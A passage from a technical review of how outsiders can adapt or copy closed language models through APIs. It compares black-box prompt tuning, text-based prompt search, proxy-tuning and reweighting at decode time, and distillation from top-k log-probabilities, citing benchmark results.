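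The first row also shows that a search can succeed with very rough estimates. The median of 11,550 queries is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single full gradient by testing each number separately.

### Black-Box Tuning

A language model first converts each token into a vector, which can change by tiny amounts even though the token can't. A continuous prompt is made of such vectors and doesn't have to correspond to real words, so an optimiser can adjust it as finely as an image.

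Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, optimised continuous prompts for RoBERTa-large, an open model that fills in blanks in sentences. Each prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 numbers in total. They searched over only 500 numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into changes to the full prompt. This could plausibly work because earlier researchers had achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on RoBERTa by adjusting a few hundred numbers in a similar way.

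Sun and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. Like the two-point estimate, it uses only function values and works less well as the number of dimensions grows. They allowed 8,000 calls per task, while measuring the slope once along each of the 500 dimensions would take 1,000. Each call covered the whole training set, so with 16 examples for each of two classes, the model processed up to 256,000 texts.

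Their seven test tasks involved judging sentiment, sorting texts by topic, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average score was 83.9, compared with 78.9 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same few examples. They suspected that gradient-based training had overfitted the small training sets.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because on the three tasks with pairs of sentences, the search started from a prompt already trained on a large public dataset for a related task. Ordinary fine-tuning had no such head start. Without the head start, the method's average fell to 73.0, and its score on one of the three tasks fell from 83.8 to 46.6, below the 54.6 from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did much better on a task with 14 topics (98.0 to 87.8). Even without the head start, the method clearly beat handwritten prompts (62.6)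 and prompts that contained worked examples (59.4).

The method also needs an unusual API that accepts vectors as prompts and returns logits for the possible label words. Sun and colleagues tested the method on a model they ran themselves. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* that most commercial APIs don't accept continuous vectors.

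A later version, BBTv2, is even further from what a customer can do. According to *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024), it inserts prompt vectors at every intermediate layer. Researchers still use the original setting to compare optimisers, as in *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025). These results show how well an optimiser searches, but not what an outsider could achieve through a commercial text API.

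### Text prompts on the GPT-3 API

Diao and colleagues avoided the problem by searching over ordinary tokens. Their method gradually adjusts the probability of each candidate word at each place in the prompt, because the words themselves can't change gradually. It draws several prompts from these probabilities, measures the closed model's loss on each, and raises the probabilities of words that appeared in prompts that did better than average.

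This technique, called a policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It is closely related to the two-point estimate. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that common zeroth-order estimates are equivalent to policy gradients with suitable baselines (the reference scores they subtract).

Diao and colleagues tested their method on four sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. They used eleven classification tasks with only a few training examples per class, and compared it with OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The table gives the average score on the tasks, with the cost of API calls for training and testing in brackets:

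| Model | Handwritten prompt | Examples in the prompt | Optimised text prompt | OpenAI's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 28.0 ($0.50) | 32.2 ($5.70) | 36.4 ($3.20) | 37.8 ($5.60) |
| Babbage | 35.6 ($0.60) | 38.1 ($7.10) | 43.0 ($4.00) | 40.7 ($8.50) |
| Curie | 38.1 ($2.50) | 41.6 ($28.50) | 44.8 ($16.20) | 45.0 ($42.30) |
| Davinci (largest) | 44.0 ($25.00) | 49.8 ($206.10) | 55.0 ($161.50) | 57.2 ($423.20) |

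The optimised prompts came within about two points of fine-tuning on every model and cost roughly half as much or less. They beat fine-tuning on Babbage, but only because of one task, working out why one scientific paper cites another. Fine-tuning scored 5.2 on that task, compared with 31.4 for a handwritten prompt, so something probably went wrong. On the other ten tasks, fine-tuning led 44.3 to 43.2.

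In further tests on Babbage with two of the tasks, training converged within 12,000 calls at every prompt length tried. The method required only text as input, but it needed scores as output. The main experiments used cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logprob of the right label. The alternative tested, hinge loss, also depends on the scores of the label words and worked about as well.

Diao and colleagues also compared methods on RoBERTa-large, with a limit of 8,000 calls. Their text prompts averaged 45.8 on the eleven tasks, against 43.1 for Black-Box Tuning, so the restriction to real words did no apparent harm. Full fine-tuning reached 51.5. The text prompts also beat continuous prompts trained with true gradients, which averaged 43.2, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers added training examples on two of the tasks. Estimated gradients therefore seem to do as well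 as real ones mainly when there is too little data to use the real ones well.

The search produced prompts that were lists of common words with no obvious meaning. One, for sorting sentences from medical abstracts, begins "go such time part event city". Prompts found using one set of film reviews also improved results on two other sets of reviews, so the improvement didn't depend only on quirks of the original training examples. Researchers have also used score-guided search to find adversarial prompts.

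All of these tasks end in a single label word, which makes scoring simple, but the number of calls is still a burden. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider it prohibitively expensive to call the closed model at every training step, and rely mostly on a second model that the outsider can train.

### Why MeZO is not a method for outsiders

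MeZO, the method that Malladi and colleagues introduced, does not let customers fine-tune closed models, although it is easy to think that it does. It fine-tunes "with just forward passes", which are ordinary runs of a model from input to output, and every API call triggers at least one.

But in MeZO, x is the model's weights. The algorithm measures the loss with a small random amount added to each weight, measures it again with the same amount subtracted, and then updates the weights. A customer can't change the weights. Variants of MeZO adjust fewer numbers, but these are also inside the model. MeZO is meant to save memory for people who already have the weights. Backpropagation must store many intermediate results, and in the researchers' tests it needed up to 12 times as much memory as MeZO.

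MeZO is still relevant as evidence about zeroth-order estimation. With 1,000 training examples and a 13-billion-parameter model, it came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning, or did better, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for fine-tuning. If the number of steps needed really grew in proportion to the number of weights, 20,000 would have been far too few. Malladi and colleagues explain the result with a theory that the number of steps depends on how many directions have much effect on the loss, and they argue that pre-training and a suitable prompt keep those directions few. The same idea would explain why 500 numbers were enough for Black-Box Tuning.

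The performance gap between training with estimated gradients and training with true ones can be larger when data is scarce. In *AdaMeZO* (2026), MeZO averaged 64.8 on six tasks with 16 training examples per class, while ordinary gradient-based training averaged 73.0.

Malladi and colleagues also directly compared scores and labels on language tasks. They used MeZO to train RoBERTa-large twice on each task, once with cross-entropy as the objective (using scores) and once with accuracy (using labels). The results were almost the same on two-class sentiment classification, at 93.3% and 92.7%, but on sorting questions by type they were 94.3% and 68.6%. The value of scores therefore varies widely between tasks. Sun and colleagues also found that cross-entropy and hinge loss guided their search much better than accuracy did.

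### Searching with text alone

An outsider who receives only text from a closed model can still calculate a score by checking the model's answers. Several methods use such scores to guide a search over continuous vectors without sending them to the closed model. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) describes one of these methods, InstructZero. InstructZero feeds the vectors to an open model, which turns them into a written instruction. The closed model receives the instruction as text, and the outsider scores its answers on a set of test questions.

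This can take far fewer queries than the earlier experiments used. *PRESTO* (2025) tested 30 tasks with a budget of 165 queries each. Different vectors often lead the open model to write the same instruction, so one query can provide a score for all of those vectors. On average, the method obtained scores for more than 2,300 vectors.

Other methods replace the numerical search with a language model that reads the results and rewrites the prompt. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) separates successes from failures so the rewrite can correct mistakes and preserve what already works. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model the current prompt, the text from several attempts at the task, and an explanation of what went wrong, such as an error message. The model diagnoses the problem and writes a new prompt,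 which GEPA keeps if it scores better on a small batch of examples. GEPA builds on a varied pool of prompts that each do best on some example, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

The resulting prompts look very different from the word lists that Diao and colleagues found. For a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into detailed instructions for finding whatever the first search missed.

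Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights using numerical rewards. On Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The comparison required an open model because the reinforcement learning needed access to the weights.

On GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, the main rival was MIPROv2, which uses measured accuracy to choose instructions and worked examples. Lee and colleagues added their own method, Feedback Descent, which compares each new prompt with the best one so far and keeps a record of written feedback. They report these scores, with the same budget of attempts for each method:

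| Task | Default prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| Passing on requests without private details | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 85.7 |

The two methods that use written feedback averaged about 67, compared with 60 for MIPROv2 and 53 for the default prompts. None of the methods needed logprobs, so text was enough to improve a closed model substantially on these tasks. Written feedback was also more useful than accuracy alone.

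Lee and colleagues suggest that written feedback works somewhat like a gradient, because it shows what to change as well as whether the last change helped. They accept that it is not literally a gradient and offers no comparable guarantee of reaching a good solution. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the analogy.

The most direct test of feedback was on a different problem, designing drug-like molecules. Feedback Descent averaged 9.91 on a measure that combines how strongly a molecule should bind to its target with how suitable it is as a drug. When the language model was told only whether each new molecule was better than the last, the average was 8.17, barely above the 8.13 from generating molecules with no feedback. However, the full feedback included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, so the gain may have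 come from this extra information rather than from putting the feedback into words.

None of these studies runs the same prompt search on a closed model twice, once with logprobs and once with only text. The experiments with GPT-3 used logprobs for tasks with one-word answers, while those with GPT-4.1 mini used text for tasks with several steps. In multi-step tasks, the final answer depends on the text the model writes before it, so the probability of a single token is a much weaker guide to whether a prompt is good. Logprobs are probably most useful for short answers from a fixed list, especially if the outsider has few examples and no explanation of the mistakes.

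## Experiments on steering a closed model's output with a second model

Unlike prompt search, decode-time steering changes a closed model's output directly, usually with the help of a proxy model, a smaller model that the outsider owns and can train.

### How proxy-tuning works

The best-known method of this kind is proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested on open models and on GPT-3.5. The outsider keeps two copies of a small model and trains one of them further on the task. At each step, both copies and the large model read the same text and give every token a logit. The outsider then computes:

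combined logits = large model + (tuned small model − untuned small model)

The subtraction isolates what the training changed. Without it, adding the small tuned model's logits would also bring in that model's general predictions of which words are likely, which are worse than the large model's.

Suppose the large model again gives tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and 0, or probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The untuned small model gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tuned one gives 0.5, 1.5 and 0. Tuning therefore shifts the small model's logits by −1, +1 and 0, and adding these shifts to the large model's logits gives 1, 2 and 0. A's probability falls to 0.24 and B's rises to 0.67. The large model can still outweigh the small ones if it favors a token strongly enough. If it had given A a logit of 5, A would still have a probability of 0.87 after the same shifts.

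Logprobs work as well as logits here because the two differ by the same constant for every token, and softmax removes that constant. The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

The equation comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling attributes such as toxicity. In *CombLM*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023) had also combined a large model with a small fine-tuned one, but instead of using an untuned copy of the small model, they trained a small network to set the weight of each model's probabilities. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Amazon reviews, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 20.4, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 17.0, and one of the combinations scored 15.5. When they replaced the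 tuned small model with an untuned one, the combination was hardly better than the large model alone, so the gain didn't come simply from averaging two models. Both models were open, and Ormazabal and colleagues ruled out proprietary models because they needed to know which kinds of text were new to the model.

### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closed

The main experiments in Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Each size has a raw version, which simply continues text, and a chat version that Meta trained to follow instructions. The researchers steered the raw 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models with the 7-billion pair, and compared the results with Meta's own chat models. These are the scores for the largest model:

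| Test | Raw 70B | Steered 70B | 70B chat | 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic output (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading questions, written answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

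On average, steering the raw model closed 88.1% of the gap between it and the chat model at this size, and 91.1% at 13 billion parameters. Steering closed only about half the gap on arithmetic, but it beat the chat model on written answers to misleading questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which steering leaves intact.

The last column shows that the small chat model alone would have closed about 76% of the gap by the same measure, so the 70-billion-parameter model contributed only about another 12 percentage points. Most of the gap existed because a raw model hardly responds to instructions, and a small chat model can correct that. Commercial closed models already follow instructions, so an outsider who steers one can't expect a similar gain.

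When Liu and colleagues trained models for specific tasks, steering a large model with a small fine-tuned one worked better than using the small one alone. On trivia questions, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8. Steering the untuned 70-billion-parameter model with it raised the score to 62.7, almost the same as fine-tuning the large model directly (63.1). On arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 40.6, 53.9 and 67.9.

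Steering added much less on programming. In three of four comparisons, the steered model did worse than the small code model alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger model's general training helps little once the small model has specialised. Steering therefore seems most useful when the large model has relevant knowledge that the small one lacks.

The outsider can also multiply the shifts by a number to make steering stronger or weaker. On the misleading questions, stronger steering made answers more truthful, but multipliers above 0.4 also made them less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

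### The test on GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues ran one separate test on a commercial API. They tried to improve GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about news from after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. The API returned only the top five log-probabilities, so they adjusted the scores of just four tokens, the letters A to D.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for the test questions, so the training data was more relevant than a general collection of recent news would be. The small model's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with the trained and untrained versions of the small model raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is small but statistically significant, with about 3,500 questions, and it shows that a model much weaker than GPT-3.5 can supply useful corrections. However, an outsider could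 have put the retrieved articles in GPT-3.5's prompt, which requires only text access. Liu and colleagues didn't report how steering compares with that approach.

### Training the small model on the combined output

Proxy-tuning trains the small model without any information from the large, closed one. The Plugin method of Hiranandani and colleagues trains the small model, which they call the reweighting model, using both models' predictions. It multiplies the two models' probabilities, measures how well the result predicts each next token in an example text, and updates only the reweighting model. The reweighting model has little to learn where the closed model already predicts the example well.

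The method's derivation treats the closed model as if it had been trained on a corrupted version of the outsider's data, in which some tokens had been replaced by others. Describing every possible substitution would take a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, or about 10 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000. A few thousand examples can't determine that many numbers, so the method keeps only one weight per token, and the reweighting model recalculates these weights from the text so far.

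Hiranandani and colleagues tested Plugin on four writing tasks, with between 745 and 4,299 examples for training and choosing settings. The models they treated as closed were in fact open: two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for Llama on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text, here on a scale of 0 to 100. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that needs access to the weights:

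| Task | Plain prompt | Three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Fixed mix of both models | Plugin | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 32.3 | 35.3 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Sentences from lists of facts | 14.5 | 20.3 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Sentences from given words | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

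Plugin beat every method that doesn't need the weights and came close to LoRA. On Adidas descriptions, its advantage over the small model alone was within the variation between runs. In a separate comparison of 100 Adidas descriptions, three people judged the outputs, and about 81% of the time they found Plugin's version closer to the real description than the version from three-example prompting.

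The method could also counteract a bias in the large model. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama only on facts about infrastructure, 18% of its sentences on a mixed test concerned people. Adding a reweighting model trained on more varied examples raised that share to 71%, as judged by GPT-4o.

One experiment tested what scores add to prompting. The researchers ran the prompt search of Diao and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, with a budget of 75 calls, and then added Plugin to the resulting prompts. BLEU rose from 22.9 to 45.3 on restaurants, from 10.2 to 21.4 on facts, from 10.2 to 26.1 on given words, and from 4.2 to 6.2 on Adidas products. The gains are large, but GPT-2 XL is a 2019 model that follows instructions poorly. A modern closed model would respond much better to a good prompt, so the reweighting model would probably have less to correct.

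Hiranandani and colleagues conclude that providers should publish logits along with the text. They argue that prompts often can't capture things like a brand's tone, and that logits would let developers adapt a model while the provider keeps its weights secret. Liu and colleagues also ask companies to share output probabilities. The experiments support the usefulness of logits for style and wording. Hiranandani and colleagues accept that reweighting may not help with complex reasoning, since it doesn't change the model's internal representations. Publishing full logits also has a drawback for providers, because it reveals information about the output layer.

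### The Gaussian-process method

Training on the combined output usually requires the closed model's scores for every training example. Xie and colleagues tried to avoid requesting most of those scores. They built on Consistent Proxy Tuning, a 2024 method that uses the proxy-tuning equation during training as well as afterwards, so the small model learns to correct the large model's mistakes.

The method adds a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points and calculates how uncertain the estimate is. The method queries the large model on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to be unlike one another, and fits the Gaussian process to the replies. The Gaussian process then predicts the large model's logits for the other examples. When a prediction's uncertainty is high, the method queries the large model instead.

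Their main tests again used open models in place of closed ones, on eleven tasks such as classifying news and answering multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy:

| Small and large models | Large model, untouched | Small model, fully fine-tuned | Proxy-tuning | Gaussian process | Large model, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
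| Mistral 7B, v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

With Llama 2, the Gaussian-process method made 1.38% as many training calls as Consistent Proxy Tuning and had slightly higher accuracy (86.9 compared with 86.4). Ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the fine-tuned small model alone in all four model families, while the Gaussian-process method beat that small model by 1.3 to 1.7 points in three of them. Most of the improvement over the untouched large model therefore came from the labelled training data, which the small model could use by itself.

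A test with just two calls to the large model supports the same conclusion. The method still worked well at judging whether sentences are grammatical, although the Gaussian process could then predict little of the large model's behaviour. On two other tasks, extra calls did not reliably raise accuracy. Xie and colleagues think the rough predictions capture the overall structure of the large model's answers, and that the noise in them may prevent overfitting. It is also possible that the small model needed little information from the large one during training.

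They also tested the method on Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose API returned the top five logprobs. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. They made 31 calls to fit the Gaussian process, out of 2,490 training examples, and tuned four of their own Qwen3 proxies. This left Qwen-Plus unchanged. For each test question, they combined the scores from Qwen-Plus with those from a proxy, so the 31 calls cover only the training. The table gives the number of correct answers to 275 questions:

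| Size of the Qwen3 proxy | Proxy before tuning | Proxy after tuning | Tuned proxy combined with Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 182 | 222 | 251 |
| 4B | 233 | 238 | 251 |
| 8B | 236 | 241 | 254 |
| 14B | 230 | 254 | 257 |

Qwen-Plus alone answered 250 questions correctly (90.91%), and the best combination answered 257 (93.45%). But the tuned 14-billion-parameter proxy alone answered 254, also more than Qwen-Plus. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt, which needs only text, gave 252 correct answers. The test shows that the method can run within the limits of a real API, but it is too small to show reliably how much the method helps, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of well over one percentage point.

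### What is lost when only 5 or 20 tokens are visible

Both commercial tests avoided the problem of hidden tokens by asking for one answer from a short list. But for 1.8% of the news questions, none of the four answer letters appeared in GPT-3.5's top five tokens, and Liu and colleagues excluded those questions.

In ordinary writing, the outsider needs the large model's probability for each token that the small models might make more likely. Suppose the top five tokens again have probabilities of 0.60, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and training has made a hidden token, one outside the top five, 50 times as likely in the small model. Assume for simplicity that the small models' probabilities for all other tokens stay the same. If the hidden token's probability in the large model is 0.02, its combined probability is about 0.51, making it the most likely next token. If its probability in the large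 model is 0.0001, the combined probability is only 0.005. The visible scores are the same in both cases, so the outsider has to guess the hidden token's probability or leave the token out.

Seeing 20 tokens instead of five reduces the problem. A hidden token can't be more likely than any visible one, so its probability is at most 1/6 when five are visible and 1/21 when 20 are. The outsider also has more candidates to choose from. But a strong correction can still push a very unlikely token to the top. In the arithmetic experiments of Liu and colleagues, more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers put the final result after four hash symbols, an unusual format that only the small model had learned. If that marker had been outside the top 20, an outsider who could only reorder visible tokens could not have produced it. With a truncated list, an outsider can therefore change which likely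 word is chosen but may be unable to introduce new formats or specialised vocabulary, which are often the reason for adapting a model.

### Other practical conditions

The large and small models normally need the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Otherwise, a shift for one model's token may have no matching token in the other model. Liu and colleagues point out that companies often publish their tokenizers even when the model is closed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The outsider still needs a good small model that uses the same tokenizer.

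*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gets around this condition, at least for open models, by converting predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. This allowed a pair of OLMo2 models with 1 billion parameters to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family. The steered model consistently beat both the raw Llama model and the small tuned OLMo2 model.

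Steering also requires a separate call for each token, because the closed model has to continue from each word that steering picks, which might not be the word it would have produced. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the outsider would make 500 calls and submit about 625,000 input tokens, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary request. Caching could reduce the cost, but not the number of calls. The API must also let the caller supply the beginning of an answer. The GPT-3.5 API didn't, so Liu and colleagues couldn't steer answers of more than one token.

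The fixed list of logit biases from Cohen and colleagues avoids these repeated calls, because the provider applies the same list at every step. According to their analysis, the ideal correction for a token depends on how much reward the model can expect if it writes that token next and then continues as usual, which varies with the context. A fixed list is ideal only if the differences between the tokens' corrections are the same in every context. The improvement they guarantee is reduced by a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the fixed list and the ideal corrections, and with the square root of the answer's length, so quadrupling the length doubles the penalty. The list improved results on mathematics and reasoning tests, but these experiments also used open models.

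Hidden reasoning is a harder obstacle, because the outsider has no scores for the concealed tokens and can't replace them. Steering can then affect only the final answer, after the model has done most of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would matter a great deal in mathematics. On arithmetic problems, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 on the right, where it writes the result.

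### Adapting a model to private data

Steering could help a hospital or law firm get a closed model to follow in-house terminology without giving the provider its records. With proxy-tuning, the organization can train the small model on its own computers, and the provider receives only the prompt and the answer so far. Plugin offers less privacy because every training text has to pass through the closed model, even though the provider doesn't train on it.

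*CoSteer* (2025) applies a similar idea to personal information. A small model on the user's device calculates its scores twice, once with the user's private context and once without. The difference steers a larger model in the cloud, which receives only the plain question. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the method needs access to the larger model at every token. Some private information could still leak through the answer, since the cloud model must see each steered word to continue from it.

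An organisation with private data can also fine-tune an open model without using the closed one. The experiments on code and the four model families suggest this is a strong alternative when the task is narrow and examples are plentiful. The case for steering is stronger when the task also needs knowledge that the small model lacks, as with the trivia questions. But steering still depends on the provider for every token, unlike a student model trained to replace the closed one.

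## Experiments on training a copy with and without log-probabilities

A student model can learn from the teacher's text, its log-probabilities or both. Nearly every API returns text, so the value of log-probabilities for copying a model depends on how much they improve the student compared with training on text alone.

### What one sampled token teaches

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls training on the teacher's probabilities soft distillation and training on its sampled text hard distillation. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) derives ordinary training on a teacher's answers from the same kind of objective as logit matching, but with the objective applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Both methods have the same aim, but sampled text gives a noisier signal than probabilities.

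In the earlier example, the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the untrained student gives each a third. Training on the probabilities pushes the student's logits in the right direction every time. Training on one sampled token raises the logit of whichever token the teacher drew, and a third of the time that is B or C, whose logits should fall. The squares of the three correct pushes sum to 0.18. The squared error from using a single token averages 0.49, nearly three times as much.

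Sampling noise matters more as the student improves. If the student's probabilities have reached 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the correct update is tiny, but a sampled token is as random as before. The squared error is then about 66 times the squared size of the correct update. A student can therefore learn roughly what the teacher does from a modest amount of text, but needs far more to learn the exact probabilities.

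The average error equals 1 minus the sum of the teacher's squared probabilities, so it also depends on how concentrated those probabilities are. If the teacher gave A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, the error would be only about 0.02, and the copy would learn almost as much from one token as from the whole distribution. Probabilities help most where several continuations are plausible.

### The bias in top-k lists

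A top-k list has less noise than a sampled token, but it omits the probabilities of all other tokens. Suppose the top five tokens again have probabilities of 0.60, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, with 0.07 hidden. A student that trains only on the visible tokens treats every hidden token as impossible and spreads the missing 0.07 over the five visible ones, so the first gets 0.645 instead of 0.60.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, prove that this happens even if the trainer doesn't rescale the visible probabilities to sum to 1. Training pushes each visible token's logit by t − Sp, where t is the teacher's probability for the token, p is the student's, and S is the sum of the teacher's visible probabilities. The push stops only when p equals t/S, which is 0.60/0.93 in the example. More training averages out the noise from sampled text but doesn't remove this error.

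To measure the effect, Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters on web text, using a teacher with 3 billion. The table shows the students' loss, which is their average surprise at the next token in real text, and their calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

| Teacher's probabilities used | Loss | Calibration error |
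|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

With 25 tokens or fewer, the student did worse than one that had no teacher. OpenAI's maximum of 20 falls in that range. With the top 12 tokens, the update to the student's weights also pointed 58 degrees away from the update the full distribution would have given. With the top 300, it was still 30 degrees off.

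Anshumann and colleagues solved the problem by drawing tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. About 12 different tokens per position were enough to reduce the angle to 4 degrees and the loss to 2.75, the same as with the full distribution. They designed the method for developers who own the teacher and want to save storage, because storing every probability for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. An API that returns a top-k list doesn't offer random draws of this kind.

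However, much of the damage came from ignoring the hidden probability, which a trainer can account for if they know its total. When the researchers added one imaginary token to represent everything outside the top 50, the student gained 59% of the benefit of the full distribution, compared with 5% without it. When they instead assigned the hidden probability to the token that came next in the text, the top 20 gave 73% of the benefit. A trainer can calculate the hidden total from ordinary logprobs, so a top-20 list is more useful for training than the table suggests.

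A larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, gave more mixed results. The student that used the top 12 tokens predicted web text worse than the student with no teacher (a loss of 2.50 compared with 2.37), but it did better on a set of standard tests (56.6 compared with 55.6). It did worse on open-ended instructions, where another model graded the answers (58.0 compared with 60.2).

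### Scores and written solutions from the same teacher

Nie and colleagues tested that separation directly. They made a teacher by training Qwen3-0.6B on 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started from the same base model as the teacher. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds and tested the students on 500 problems.

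Students in the logit experiments saw the teacher's scores for each position in a prompt, but none of its solutions. Other students trained on 2,000 solutions that the teacher had written. Capability recovery is again the share of the teacher's 40.6-point advantage that a student gained. The researchers measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text, even for students that trained on mathematics:

| What the student learned from | Training material | KL divergence | Maths score | Capability recovery |
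|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores, simple matching | Wikipedia | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k scores, with constraints on hidden tokens | Wikipedia | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k scores | Maths prompts | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Maths prompts | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Written solutions | Maths | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |
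| Written solutions and logits | Maths and Wikipedia | 0.39 | 45.7% | 102.6% |

Training on top-k scores for the mathematics prompts recovered 11.8%, only slightly more than the 8.4% from training on Wikipedia without a teacher. Full logits on the same prompts added 44.7 points, and written solutions added another 39.6. But the top-k students trained on visible probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, a kind of target that Anshumann and colleagues found to be biased. Part of the gap between top-k scores and full logits may therefore come from the training method rather than from the lack of the hidden scores.

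Full logits on the questions could teach a student to solve them, probably in part because the teacher and student started with identical weights. Training changed the teacher's weights, which slightly altered its predictions for all kinds of text, including the questions. A student that learns to reproduce more than 150,000 logits at each position may have to make many of the same weight changes. A top-k list contains far less information about those changes.

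The last two rows are the closest to a test of what scores add to text. Adding logits raised recovery from 96.1% to 102.6%. But with 500 test problems, each maths score has a standard error of about two percentage points, or about five points of recovery, so the difference could easily be chance. Nie and colleagues also treat 102.6% as statistically indistinguishable from full recovery. Text alone had already transferred nearly everything, which left little room for improvement.

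### Why a close match didn't transfer the skill

By the researchers' measure, the student with the lowest KL divergence (0.010) closed 99% of the distance between the teacher and a student trained without a teacher, but it recovered just over half of the teacher's advantage. The student that learned from written solutions recovered nearly all of that advantage, even though its divergence was 48 times as high.

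The comparison uses Wikipedia articles, which makes it less paradoxical than it looks. A student can predict those articles almost exactly as the teacher does and still differ from it midway through a calculation. The teacher's skill also came from a relatively small change to the base model, so a student could probably score well on this measure partly by staying close to that base. Nie and colleagues describe these figures as a check for drift and advise relying on them less than on the recovery figures.

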